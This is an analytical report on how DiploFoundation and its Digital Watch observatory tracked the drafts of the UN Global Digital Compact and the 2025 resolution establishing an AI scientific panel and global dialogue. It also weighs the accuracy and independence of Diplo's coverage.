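# Diplo's tracking of the Global Digital Compact and UN negotiations on AI governance

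## Diplo and the UN process it followed

DiploFoundation (Diplo) is a non-profit organisation that trains diplomats and publishes research on digital policy. Since 2023 it has followed two linked UN negotiations. One produced the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation and artificial intelligence that member states adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. The other ended in August 2025 and set the terms for a scientific panel on AI and a yearly global dialogue on AI governance. Diplo published notes on successive drafts during both negotiations.

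### The organisation, its money and its people

The governments of Malta and Switzerland founded Diplo in 2002. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Bilateral relations Switzerland–Malta*, Switzerland still co-finances Diplo, which works on political capacity building in small states and developing countries. Diplo's profile of itself, Digital Watch's *DiploFoundation*, puts the aim more strongly, as increasing the power of such states to influence their own futures.

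DiploFoundation is a small organisation. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists 51 staff and associates, working from Malta, Geneva, Belgrade, Washington and remote locations, and income of €3.15 million, up from €2.86 million in 2023. Its main work is training, with 30 certificate courses in 2024. The income statement gives only total income, not each government's share, but the report names the main supporters elsewhere. Malta pays for scholarships and part of the online learning platform. The Swiss development agency supports work on digitalisation, and the Ford Foundation supports work with civil society groups. The US mission in Geneva supported a series of technology briefings for diplomats from small and developing countries, which ended in June 2024.

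Diplo does much of its tracking through the Geneva Internet Platform (GIP), a digital policy centre that it operates and that briefs diplomatic missions. The Swiss foreign ministry and the federal communications office started the GIP in 2014; Genève internationale's *Interview with Jovan Kurbalija, Director of the DiploFoundation* (2014) dates the inauguration to 8 April. The GIP lists three steering committee members, all Swiss authorities: the foreign ministry, the communications office and the canton of Geneva.

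Diplo and the GIP publish their findings on Digital Watch, an online observatory at dig.watch. In 2024 it carried more than 3,000 updates, and its users rose 77 per cent, from 451,000 in 2023 to about 798,000. The annual report gives the increase as 57 per cent, which is the correct figure for Diplo's other main website. The observatory publishes Diplo's own analysis and reproduces official documents, such as the United Nations' 2020 roadmap on digital cooperation, so readers need to distinguish the two.

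The updates also reach readers through Civil Society Alliances for Digital Empowerment (CADE), a four-year project that began in January 2024. Diplo coordinates the project and the European Union co-funds it to help civil society groups, especially from the Global South, take part in internet governance. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), for example, reports the resolution of August 2025 and lists Digital Watch's notes on each earlier draft. The same account on both sites therefore counts as a single source.

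Sorina Teleanu and Jovan Kurbalija matter most for the tracking. Teleanu, Diplo's director of knowledge, wrote the detailed analysis of the Compact's first draft and then a book, *Unpacking Global Digital Compact*, which Diplo released 47 days after states adopted the agreement. Kurbalija heads both Diplo and the GIP and wrote the book's preface. *Digital Diplomacy*, a Swiss government speech given in Malta, names him as Diplo's founding director.

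### From the information society summit to the scientific panel

The UN's broad debate on internet policy goes back to the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. In Geneva, states adopted a declaration of principles and a plan of action, largely about the gap between connected and unconnected countries. UN bodies have followed up on these commitments since, and states reviewed them in 2025 in the WSIS+20 review.

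Paragraph 72 of the Tunis Agenda established the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), according to the timeline of Geneva institutions in Digital Watch's *AI could be Geneva's lifeline in times of crisis*. Governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society groups meet there every year to discuss internet policy. They do not negotiate, and the forum cannot make binding decisions. Supporters value the openness this allows, while critics question what the forum achieves.

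That complaint runs through the 2019 report of the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*. The panel's 20 members, led by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma of Alibaba, judged that the IGF in its existing form had limits in dealing with new technologies. They could not agree on a remedy, so they proposed three possible designs, including a strengthened "IGF Plus", and asked the Secretary-General to consult on them. They also suggested that states mark the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020 with a "Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation". States made a general pledge that year but did not reach a fuller agreement until 2024. *Global Digital Compact*, the Digital Watch observatory's page on the process, traces the idea partly to the 2019 report.

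The dates below come from that page, from CADE and from the United Nations' *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | Secretary-General António Guterres convenes the High-level Panel |
| 10 June 2019 | The panel submits its report |
| 11 June 2020 | Guterres presents the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation |
| 2021 | Guterres proposes a Global Digital Compact in *Our Common Agenda*, a report on the future of global cooperation |
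| March–June 2023 | Rwanda and Sweden hold consultations on eight topics; in May Guterres issues a policy brief with his own proposals |
| 1 April 2024 | Sweden and Zambia publish the first draft of the Compact |
| 22 September 2024 | States adopt the Compact |
| 26 August 2025 | The General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325 on the scientific panel and the global dialogue |
| 2026 | First year of work for both bodies, with the dialogue scheduled for Geneva beside the AI for Good summit |

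Digital Watch's page is a good guide to this history, with some errors. Its main text correctly names Sweden and Zambia as the countries in charge from October 2023, but its timeline names Rwanda and Zambia. Several other timeline entries begin with "The message discusses", and one has "redacted" in place of the Compact's name. These entries look like automatic summaries that no editor reviewed.

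### How a UN text takes shape

A negotiation of this sort begins when the President of the General Assembly asks two ambassadors to run it. These co-facilitators usually come from one richer and one developing country. Sweden worked first with Rwanda and then with Zambia on the Compact, and Spain worked with Costa Rica on the 2025 resolution. States argue about the text, but the co-facilitators decide what goes into the next version, so their judgment of what states will accept shapes the result.

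The Compact process began with consultations. The office of the UN's technology envoy collected written views until 30 April 2023, and the co-facilitators held their thematic meetings and published an issues paper that September. A list of "possible structural elements" followed in February 2024. It was a table of contents with no proposed wording, and states and others had until 8 March to send comments.

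The zero draft is the first full text. Delegations go through it in meetings called readings, where they ask for paragraphs to be cut, added or softened. Three readings of the Compact's zero draft were scheduled at UN headquarters in New York, for 5 April, 2 May and 16 May 2024. After a round of comments, the co-facilitators issue a revision, called Rev.1, then Rev.2 and so on, until they think the text can pass. The order can vary, and delegations also bargain privately in corridors and by email. Readers can compare the published drafts to see which phrases were removed, but they can seldom tell who wanted the change.

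When delegates cannot agree on a phrase, they tend to use agreed language, meaning wording that states have already accepted in an earlier UN document. A government cannot easily reject a sentence it has accepted before. In the preface to Teleanu's book, which appears in Diplo's *Just-in-time publication* (2024), Kurbalija observes that the Compact's negotiators often fell back on such wording, and that concrete targets grew fewer as the drafts advanced. Only readers who know the texts of WSIS or of the UN's Economic and Social Council can recognise the reused wording and tell that it settled a dispute.

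The last stage is often a silence procedure. The co-facilitators circulate what they hope is the final text and set a deadline, commonly 72 hours away. If no state objects by then, the text counts as agreed. One objection "breaks silence" and can reopen the talks, which gives a single determined government considerable leverage. The procedure also puts missions that have lost track of the talks at a disadvantage, because a delegation that fails to read the text in time has in effect consented to it. It can still speak or ask for a vote when the Assembly meets, but doing so then is politically much harder.

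### The case for a tracking service

Delegates negotiating the 2025 resolution on two new bodies had to follow seven texts in six months. Costa Rica and Spain issued an elements paper on 28 February, a zero draft on 19 March and four revisions between 15 May and 17 July, the later ones about three weeks apart. The Assembly adopted the final version on 26 August. A delegate who wanted to respond had to compare each version with the one before, find out what the changes meant and get instructions from the capital. Preparations for WSIS+20 were under way in the same months, and a diplomat in a small mission may also cover trade or health.

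In the preface, Kurbalija writes that the UN and its members lack the money, people and institutions to follow "the mushrooming number of policy initiatives" on AI and digitalisation. He thinks the problem is worst for small and developing countries, which are already the least represented. The GIP adds that some of these states cannot afford a mission in Geneva. Diplomats posted to Geneva, where many technical agencies are based, also had difficulty following the Compact because its readings took place in New York.

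Diplo supports diplomats through direct contact as well as written work. The GIP runs a Tech Attachés Circle, an informal group for Geneva diplomats who handle digital issues, with special attention to small and developing states. The group met on 9 April 2024 to review the Compact's zero draft, eight days after its publication and more than three weeks before the second reading, so missions had time to act on what they learned. According to DiploFoundation, the GIP team held more than 60 briefings and consultations that year.

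Diplo sells courses and seeks grants to meet the need it describes, so outside support for its argument matters. The High-level Panel made much the same point in 2019, saying that digital policy forums overlap, that there is "no simple entry point", and that developing countries with small budgets find it especially hard to be heard. But Kurbalija helped to run the panel's secretariat, so the panel's agreement is weak support. Its count of who took part in its own consultations is better evidence. Among roughly 1,200 core participants, 20 per cent came from North America and 19 per cent from Europe, against 13 per cent from sub-Saharan Africa and 8 per cent from Latin America and the Caribbean. The secretariat tried to reach as many regions as possible, but acknowledged in its report that it did not wholly avoid a skew towards Western voices. These figures describe consultations and not formal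 negotiations, where every member state has a seat, but they suggest that making a process open is not enough to get people to take part.

### Kurbalija's UN post and Diplo's independence

UN records are clear about Kurbalija's earlier role. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2018), the press release that launched the panel, lists two people with the identical title of executive director of its secretariat: Kurbalija and Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat. The panel's final report repeats the listing, and the UN's page on the panel describes the secretariat as "co-led" by the two. Neither chaired the panel, which was the task of Gates and Ma. The biography in the 's

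 own directory, *Amandeep Singh Gill*, calls Gill co-lead of the panel itself, which is shorthand for the secretariat post.

Gill became the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology in June 2022, as the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Amandeep Singh Gill of India Envoy on Technology* (2022) records. The 2019 report had anticipated such a post. Gill's office then ran the public consultation on the Compact, and Gill later sat on the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. Diplo was therefore reporting on a process in which a former close colleague of its director held a leading UN job. In the 2024 preface, Kurbalija writes that the envoy "brings the necessary experience and expertise", without naming Gill or mentioning that the two had worked together.

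Similar links existed earlier. Switzerland and the Ford Foundation, both supporters of Diplo, also gave the panel money or in-kind support. The panel thanked Diplo and the GIP as partners in its consultations. When Kurbalija presented the findings at a European internet conference in June 2019, Diplo's observatory covered the session in Digital Watch's *Digital cooperation* (2019) and introduced him by his UN title.

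Diplo makes strong claims for its impartiality. The GIP calls itself a "neutral and inclusive space" and says most global actors recognise it as a place for different views. Kurbalija describes Teleanu's book as balanced, notes that it uses colour to separate fact from interpretation, and says it is written from the standpoint of the UN's core mission and the public interest. He concedes that people can contest what the public interest is. This separation is a safeguard because readers can check the factual part against the published drafts. Kurbalija's judgement that the book is balanced is weaker evidence, since he is Teleanu's director.

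In its annual report, Diplo calls the GIP "trusted and neutral" and, in the next paragraph, credits it with "contributing directly to Switzerland's foreign policy goals in the digital sphere". The GIP can be neutral in the narrow sense of giving every delegation the floor and still serve its sponsor, Switzerland, which gains when Geneva hosts more of the world's digital diplomacy. The GIP promotes the city on its website with the claim that Geneva handles more than half of digital policy issues, a figure from a study Diplo carried out in 2013. Diplo's board, led by a former Swiss ambassador, includes Malta's ambassador for digital affairs and Markus Kummer, who chairs the association that supports the IGF.

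None of this shows that a funder changed any of Diplo's analysis. The drafts are public, so a false report of their contents would be easy to expose. Bias is more likely in what Diplo chooses to emphasize, especially on questions where it or its sponsors have a stake: whether new UN bodies should meet in Geneva or New York, whether states should build on WSIS and the IGF or create something new, and how well the envoy's office did its job.

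## Reading the drafts of the Global Digital Compact

Diplo's work on the Compact drafts ranged from one-page summaries on Digital Watch to a book. Its public coverage was thorough up to the second revision of June 2024 but appears to have become sparser after that, when the negotiators made some of their largest cuts.

### From the first briefing to the book

The GIP began tracking the Compact before a draft existed. It briefed diplomats in February 2023 on how the planned Compact related to WSIS and the IGF, and in May on the Secretary-General's policy brief. As of spring 2024, Digital Watch's page on the process summarised each preparatory document, so readers could see which ideas were under discussion before anyone proposed wording. Digital Watch also published three model compacts that Diplo had written partly with AI.

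When Sweden and Zambia released the zero draft on 1 April 2024, Digital Watch republished it with a reading by Teleanu. It did the same for Rev.1, dated 15 May. Its news item *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024) lists the main changes, and Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) gives a similar list for Rev.2, dated 26 June.

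Diplo does not appear to have published comparable lists for Rev.3 and Rev.4. One likely reason is that these drafts were harder to get. On 19 July a group of civil society organisations complained in ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) that Rev.3, unlike the earlier revisions, was still not public.

Teleanu's book came out on 8 November. According to the launch notice, Internet Society's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact* (2024), Teleanu followed the process for 18 months. The book covers the whole negotiation, but it came out too late to help negotiators and is more useful to officials who now have to interpret the Compact. Diplo planned to keep updating it.

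### How Teleanu reads a draft

In the book's preface, published by Diplo, Kurbalija explains that Teleanu compares successive drafts because wording that keeps changing tends to indicate a dispute. Teleanu also traces phrases to earlier UN texts and uses colour to mark interpretation. Kurbalija admits that the close reading is sometimes "on the edge of linguistic pedantery".

Teleanu (2024) uses the same method in *WSIS Backgrounder*, a set of slides from 28 May 2024. The slides show changes since the zero draft in red and list the main ones, with paragraph numbers, under "Key changes". Comments appear in a separate box called "Reflections", mostly as questions. On connectivity, for example, Teleanu asks whether the absence of submarine cables is a "missed opportunity". On the digital economy, Teleanu asks which commitments anyone can act on when so many begin with "support", "promote" or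 "encourage".

The slides also list needs that Caribbean and small-island internet forums identified in April 2023, including infrastructure that can withstand natural hazards. A delegate from the region could compare those needs with the draft on a single page.

One table traces each topic back to 2021. In *Our Common Agenda*, the item on AI was to promote regulation. This became "agile governance" in the 2023 policy brief and "governing" emerging technologies in the zero draft. The word "regulation" had therefore disappeared from the heading before states began to negotiate, so comparing only the numbered drafts would miss the change.

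### The AI panel and the dialogue

The zero draft proposed an International Scientific Panel on AI, which would assess risks and opportunities, report every six months and give early warning where necessary. It also proposed a yearly global dialogue among experts from civil society, universities, the technical community and companies, along with staff of government AI safety institutes.

Rev.1 widened the panel's subject to "AI and Emerging Technologies" and dropped the six-month interval and the early warnings. It also replaced the dialogue with an "International Contact Group on AI Governance". The group's members would be government experts, and other groups would support its work from outside.

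Rev.2 reversed both changes. The panel deals only with AI again, reports every year and has "balanced geographic representation". The annual dialogue also returns, but as a meeting that "brings together Member States", with other groups providing input. United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), the draft that the co-facilitators put under silence procedure, opens the dialogue to governments "and all relevant stakeholders", but no longer requires annual meetings of the dialogue or annual reports from the panel. States adopted both bodies in similar terms and left the details to the 2025 talks.

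Digital Watch's summaries cover only part of this. The item on Rev.1 notes that the dialogue became a contact group, but not that its membership had narrowed to government experts. The item on Rev.2 describes the next step as "reverting to the idea of a Global Dialogue". Rev.2 restored the name, but it did not include experts from outside government as participants, as the zero draft had. For companies, researchers and campaigners, this mattered more than the name. Teleanu's slides set out the old and new membership, so people at the briefing got a fuller account than readers of the website summary.

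### The Internet Governance Forum

The zero draft called the IGF "a key multistakeholder platform" and did not mention money. Rev.1 called it "the central forum for multistakeholder discussion on public policy issues related to the Internet" and said states would give it "financial support". Teleanu identified the new description as language from Tunis.

Teleanu also notes in the slides that people often cite the part of the Tunis mandate about discussing public policy, but often ignore the part that lets the IGF identify emerging issues and, where appropriate, make recommendations. Rev.1 includes only the first part, so when the co-facilitators returned to agreed language, they chose the less demanding part of the mandate.

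The record rarely includes reasons, but here Teleanu quotes the co-facilitators as saying they did "not seek to prejudice" the WSIS+20 review, which was due to consider the IGF's mandate the following year, and so had kept the section short.

Rev.2 kept the financial support and added a reference to the NETmundial principles, which came out of a 2014 meeting on internet governance in São Paulo. Rev.3 dropped that reference. It also upgraded its description of the IGF to "the primary multistakeholder platform" for discussing internet governance, which survived into the adopted Compact, but replaced "financial support" with "voluntary funding". The older phrase left open the possibility of money from the regular UN budget, while the new one pointed to donations.

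### Numerical targets

Kurbalija's statement that concrete targets became fewer is easy to test. The table shows the main figures in each draft.

| Target | Zero draft | Rev.1 | Rev.2 | Rev.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of basic broadband, as a share of average income among the poorest 40 percent | under 2 percent | under 2 percent | under 2 percent | no figure |
| Minimum internet speed | 10 Mb/s | 10 Mb/s | no figure | no figure |
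| People with basic digital skills | 80 percent | at least 80 percent | at least 80 percent | no figure |
| People with intermediate or advanced skills | at least 60 percent | at least 60 percent | at least 60 percent | no figure |
| Emissions from digital equipment | carbon neutral | net zero | designed to allow net zero by 2050 | no target |
| Increase in funding for development data | 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
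| Increase in data for monitoring the development goals | 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Global fund for AI | $100 million | $100 million | no amount | no fund |

The zero draft and Rev.1 each have eight of these targets, Rev.2 has six and Rev.3 has two. Kurbalija's claim is correct, and he rightly limited it to "certain commitments", because the two data targets remained until at least Rev.3.

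The count does not include some smaller changes. In Rev.1 the co-facilitators changed "our goal is" to "we will aim for" in the clauses on broadband prices and speed, which weakened them but left the numbers unchanged. Rev.2 gave the emissions target a date but loosened the requirement, so that equipment only had to be "sustainably designed to be able to achieve" net zero.

The replacement wording is very loose. The United Nations text of Rev.3 calls for broadband at a price "accessible to the widest section of the population" and for "maximum coverage" of basic skills for "as many as possible". The adopted Compact uses the same wording. A researcher can identify the countries where prices exceed a 2 percent threshold, but no one can show that a country has missed the new aim.

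Digital Watch reported that Rev.2 dropped the speed target and the fund's $100 million. Rev.3 dropped four of the remaining six targets, but Digital Watch seems to have published no summary of that draft. A delegate who relied on the website would have gone into the final weeks believing that the 2 percent and 80 percent figures were still in the text.

### Broken silence and a late amendment

Sweden and Zambia hoped that Rev.3 would be the last version. They circulated it on 12 July and gave states 72 hours to object, with a deadline of 3 p.m. in New York on 16 July, according to the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024). States objected. In *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024), the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, counts more than ten states that objected before the September summit.

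Their objections are harder to establish. *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024), a blog post based on indirect information, lists the sections on internet governance, AI and follow-up as the main ones under renegotiation. It does not list the paragraphs on broadband prices and digital skills. If the list is correct, states had largely accepted the loss of those targets by July.

The co-facilitators put out Rev.4 on 28 August with a deadline of the following afternoon, and states broke the silence again. DENIC, the registry for German internet addresses, reported only slight differences from Rev.3 in *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024). But the DNS Research Federation, which studies the domain name system, thought the promises to build on WSIS had been badly weakened. It also noticed that internet governance, which "must remain" global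 in Rev.3, would now merely "continue to be global", a change it judged "good enough".

The last obstacle was an amendment to the Pact for the Future that Russia and a few other states, including Belarus, Iran, North Korea and Syria, proposed at the summit itself. It would have barred the UN from intervening in states' domestic affairs. The General Assembly voted not to act on it. Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2024) reports that the Pact and its annexes then passed by consensus, and the official record, UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024), confirms that there was no vote on the text. The amendment targeted the Pact as a whole, but it could have delayed the Compact too if it had succeeded.

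### Checking Diplo's summary of Rev.1

Digital Watch reported that objective 5 had changed from "govern emerging technologies" to "enhance international governance" of them. It quoted the section heading in Rev.1 but did not mention that the list of objectives in paragraph 7 used "strengthen" instead of "enhance". Teleanu's slides contain both verbs on different pages. In Rev.2, the co-facilitators used "enhance" in both places.

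The other changes in the summary match the text, but it omits some changes, mainly deletions. The only deletion it reports is that the co-facilitators dropped a commitment to "Data Free Flow with Trust", a concept for moving data across borders. Teleanu's slides list three more deletions among the key changes: a commitment to recognise a standard for digital public goods, a reference to regional data protection laws, and an invitation to two UN commissions to develop data definitions.

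Digital Watch also missed a change in how states would review the Compact. The zero draft included a high-level review every two years, but Rev.1 included only a single meeting. AUDRi, a campaign for digital rights, reported in its *Update on negotiations for the Global Digital Compact* (2024) that monitoring had become weaker. Digital Watch acknowledged the earlier change only in June, when it described Rev.2 as going "back to the idea of" periodic reviews.

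One omission in Diplo's summary counts against the suspicion that Diplo favours its Swiss sponsors' interests. The zero draft provided for a new UN digital office with "a liaison presence in Geneva". Rev.1 kept the office but dropped the reference to Geneva, and the summary does not mention the change. If Diplo were always promoting Geneva's interests, it would probably have put this near the top.

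Readers should also be careful with the republished drafts. In Digital Watch's copy of Rev.1, paragraph 21 skips from (c) to (e). The missing item appears to be the call for technical assistance to developing countries that is included in Teleanu's slides. The UN's own file is safer for exact wording.

### Recording changes and judging them

Diplo's method works best when it follows one clause through several drafts. Digital Watch's item on Rev.2 sets out three versions of a plan for a UN advisory service on digital human rights. States first "request" a proposal for the service, then "support" the Secretary-General's call for it, and finally "take note of" work that the UN human rights office is already doing. Readers can see the commitment weaken and judge the change for themselves. Digital Watch calls the new language "lighter", which is a judgement, but readers can check it against the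 quotations.

The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, instead judged the drafts clause by clause. Its *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Matrix* (2024) sets clauses beside columns headed "concerning" and "positive", with a reason for each verdict. Its *GDC Zero Draft.Rev1 Matrix* (2024) marks the principle that all stakeholders should take part "Retain" and calls it "an excellent element". A delegate can turn such a table directly into negotiating points. It is much less useful to a government that wants more state control over the internet, because the verdicts are based on the opposite aim.

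Groups with a direct stake also responded quickly. ICANN (2024), which coordinates internet domain names, had a side-by-side table of internet governance clauses from the zero draft to Rev.3 ready on 12 July, the day Rev.3 went out. Three days later, it explained the new wording in *Internet Governance and the Global Digital Compact* (2024). The Internet Society published a matrix for Rev.3 the same day, limited to the most pressing issues because of the silence procedure. Neither organisation's material could replace a summary of the whole draft, which Diplo had provided in May and June. Small missions probably needed such a summary most in July.

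Other readers cared less about the wording than about whether the Compact would do any good. Bot Populi's *Back-sliding to a failed free market playbook* attacks the reliance on private investment in AI, citing a Meta translation model that covered 200 languages but had many quality problems in some African ones, including Amharic. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *A New Era in Digital Governance* praises the attention to women and girls as "bold and forward-thinking" but accepts that funding still had to be found. Komaitis (2024), in *a brave new reality after the UN’s Global Digital Compact*, objects to the process, calling such negotiations "convoluted" and "out of reach". A May 2025 policy brief from the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, welcomes the Compact but finds "considerable confusion" about how it fits with existing UN bodies.

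A list of changes cannot settle these arguments. It shows, for instance, that the AI fund lost its $100 million in Rev.2, but not which governments wanted that or whether private investors will fill the gap. Teleanu's "Reflections" partly address such questions. On the AI section of Rev.1, they ask what the panel is supposed to do, what will happen to its findings and "What really changed?", and leave the answers to the delegates.

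## From the UN AI advisory body to the scientific panel and global dialogue

Delegates took up Teleanu's questions about the panel in a second negotiation, from January to August 2025. Diplo published an update on every draft, whereas its coverage of the Compact had become sparser towards the end. An expert group appointed by Guterres made the fullest case for the panel and the dialogue, and Diplo covered that case mostly by republishing UN texts.

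### The advisory body's two reports

Guterres formed the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its 39 members came from government, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. They published their interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), that December. They agreed that there was a "global governance deficit", in which a few companies in even fewer states developed AI and took most of the gains, while many countries in the Global South had little part in discussions about rules. One idea for sharing the benefits was a "distributed-CERN", a network of AI research centres modelled on the European particle physics laboratory.

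In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN AI Advisory Body checked which countries had joined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's principles. The G7 countries had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none. Those 118 included 48 of Africa's 54 states but none of the 29 in the UN's Western group.

The report made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network of training centres, a global fund, a framework for AI data and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel* quotes paragraph 56 of the Compact, in which states committed themselves to the first two. Neither the Compact nor the 2025 resolution created any of the other five in the form the advisory body proposed. The UN does have an Office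 for Digital and Emerging Technologies, but its remit is wider than AI.

States also scaled back the proposals they adopted. The advisory body wanted the dialogue to meet twice a year and to let governments share serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed their agencies. The 2025 resolution provides for one meeting a year, and its list of topics omits incidents.

Minkara, writing for the UN Information Center in Washington, calls the panel "the direct product of a recommendation" by the advisory body. But the Compact's zero draft already included both the panel and the global dialogue five months before the advisory body's final report. The advisory body probably influenced the Compact earlier, through its interim report and people involved in both processes, such as Gill.

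Digital Watch republished both reports in full and credited them to the UN, and Diplo seems to have added little analysis of its own. The reports' comparisons with other international bodies therefore come from the UN experts, not from Diplo or Kurbalija. In Digital Watch's copy, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation as precedents for the panel. Both assess evidence, while a different body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, carries out nuclear inspections. The report discusses an international AI agency under a heading phrased as a question, but does not include one in its seven recommendations.

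The AI panel is also less like the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, than it seems. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, whereas under the AI panel's mandate states can only give their views, at up to two meetings a year with its co-chairs.

### Who would choose the panel

The elements paper of February 2025 promised independent experts and a "transparent nomination process", in the words of CADE's *Elements Paper for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. It did not specify who would choose the experts, and the co-facilitators proposed a different answer in each of the next three drafts.

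The zero draft divided the panel into two committees. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), the Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20, and the General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40. The experts would define the research, set up working groups and oversee every report, while the advisers would contribute. States would therefore have had no vote on the members of the committee with authority.

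Rev.1 merged the two committees into a single panel of 40. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a separate appointment committee of 20 would choose the members. The Secretary-General would name half of this committee, and states would elect the other half through a new "Plenary on AI". The Plenary would be a permanent body of the Assembly. It would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work and would help decide where and when the dialogue met.

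Costa Rica and Spain dropped both the committee and the Plenary in Rev.2. Instead, the Secretary-General would issue an open call and recommend a "closed list" of 40 names for the Assembly to appoint. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reports this change accurately and without comment. Global Partners Digital (2025), a group that works on human rights online, called Rev.2 a "clear regression" because it gave states more control over appointments. It also objected that other groups would now take part in only one plenary segment. According to CADE, the thematic discussions in Rev.1 were to be multistakeholder. The co-facilitators used that word only for the plenary meeting in Rev.2, a change CADE did not list.

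CADE's updates also give different dates for the first dialogue. The update on Rev.1 places it beside the AI for Good summit in 2026, while the one on Rev.2 states that Rev.1 "aimed for a first dialogue in 2025". The earlier update is probably right, since it names the event. The zero draft had planned a first meeting in New York in September 2025, so the later update may compare Rev.2 with the wrong draft. The better source for the date is the United Nations' own file, *AI Panel and Dialogue ToR and Modalities Rev 1* (2025).

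### Limits on members and subjects

Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) lists stricter rules in Rev.3: a ban on UN employees, a limit of two members per nationality, and compulsory disclosure of conflicts of interest, where Rev.2 had only encouraged disclosure. Rev.4 changed the limit to two members per affiliation, as CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) notes. One country could then have filled many seats if its experts worked for different employers.

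States closed this gap in the final text. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the adopted resolution, allows no more than two members "of the same nationality or affiliation". CADE's account of the adoption does not mention this limit, so readers who relied on its updates would know only the rule in Rev.4. The updates also omit a change in the weight given to nominations. Under Rev.3, the Secretary-General was to give "due consideration" to nominations from states and others. Rev.4 removed the phrase, and the adopted text restored it only for nominations from states.

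Digital Watch describes the exclusion of military AI as new in Rev.3. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* for Rev.2 already described the Compact as limited to "the non-military domain", but Rev.3 was the first draft to apply the limit to the resolution itself. In Rev.4, the co-facilitators also applied it to the activities of the panel and the dialogue. CADE did not report that change, although it had the larger practical effect because it keeps the panel from assessing autonomous weapons. The advisory body had said these weapons raised serious legal and humanitarian questions.

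CADE misread one other change in Rev.4. It reported that the language on training and other help for developing countries had grown stronger because "shall contribute" had become "will contribute". In UN drafting, "shall" normally expresses an obligation and "will" an expectation. The paragraph's opening verb also became weaker. In the UN texts, the Assembly "decides" in Rev.3 but only "stresses" in Rev.4.

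### From a resolution to "common understandings"

The hardest question was whether the dialogue should lead to an agreed text. Each dialogue would end with a summary by its two co-chairs, which commits nobody. From Rev.1 on, the drafts provided for more than this summary, and paragraph 8 of the later drafts shows how far states were willing to move toward an agreed text.

| Version | Planned result | Who would lead the talks | Status of the result |
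|---|---|---|---|
| Rev.1, 15 May | Declaration on AI governance | Co-chairs of the dialogue, in years when it meets in New York | Adopted by the General Assembly |
| Rev.2, 4 June | "Substantive chapter" on AI governance | Not specified | Part of the 2027 review of the Compact |
| Rev.3, 24 June | Separate resolution on AI governance | Two new co-facilitators | Adopted before the review |
| Rev.4, 17 July | Negotiated declaration | Co-facilitators of the review | Input to the review, open to endorsement by other groups |
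| Adopted text, 26 August | "Common understandings" on priority areas | Co-chairs of the second dialogue | Input to the review |

A General Assembly resolution on AI governance would not have bound states, but would have given later negotiators agreed language. The declaration in Rev.4 was weaker because it would only have fed into the review. The adopted text replaces "negotiations" with "consultations" and does not call for a declaration. States are still supposed to agree on something, but they can do so without a formal document. Companies and civil society groups, which could have endorsed the declaration, can now only contribute views beforehand.

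CADE's report on the adoption clearly follows the last three versions and calls the final change the most significant since Rev.4. It adds that the proposed resolution "proved to be a contentious point during the negotiations", which readers could not have learned from the drafts. Diplo's tracking is most useful here because it shows diplomats in one paragraph what states gave up.

However, the account begins with Rev.3, which makes the change look like a steady retreat. Rev.1 had included a declaration for the Assembly to adopt, which the co-facilitators cut to a chapter in Rev.2. Rev.3 was therefore an attempt to restore some ambition, and the restoration lasted about three weeks. CADE's update on Rev.2 mentions neither the chapter nor the loss of the declaration, so readers could not have reconstructed this sequence from CADE's updates alone.

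States also had little time to negotiate the later drafts. The UN's calendar, *AI Panel and Dialogue* (United Nations, 2025), lists five readings of the zero draft and three of Rev.1, then one informal consultation on Rev.2 and no meetings on Rev.3 or Rev.4. In a letter published with Rev.4 (United Nations, 2025), the co-facilitators announced a silence procedure ending at 1 p.m. the next day. In its update on Rev.4, CADE wrote only that states "continue negotiations" and did not mention the deadline, which was probably the most urgent news that day for a small mission. Since the adopted text differs from Rev.4, the silence was almost certainly broken, but the published documents do not show who objected.

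The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, according to its record. CADE described the news as "a turning point in global AI governance". That description is generous, since the same article later explains that states had just weakened the text's main provision on future agreement.

### The vote on the panel's members

The consensus had ended by February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026) gives these figures and reports that the United States had asked for the vote. It does not mention that only 121 of the UN's 193 members took part, so the votes in favour came from about 61% of the membership.

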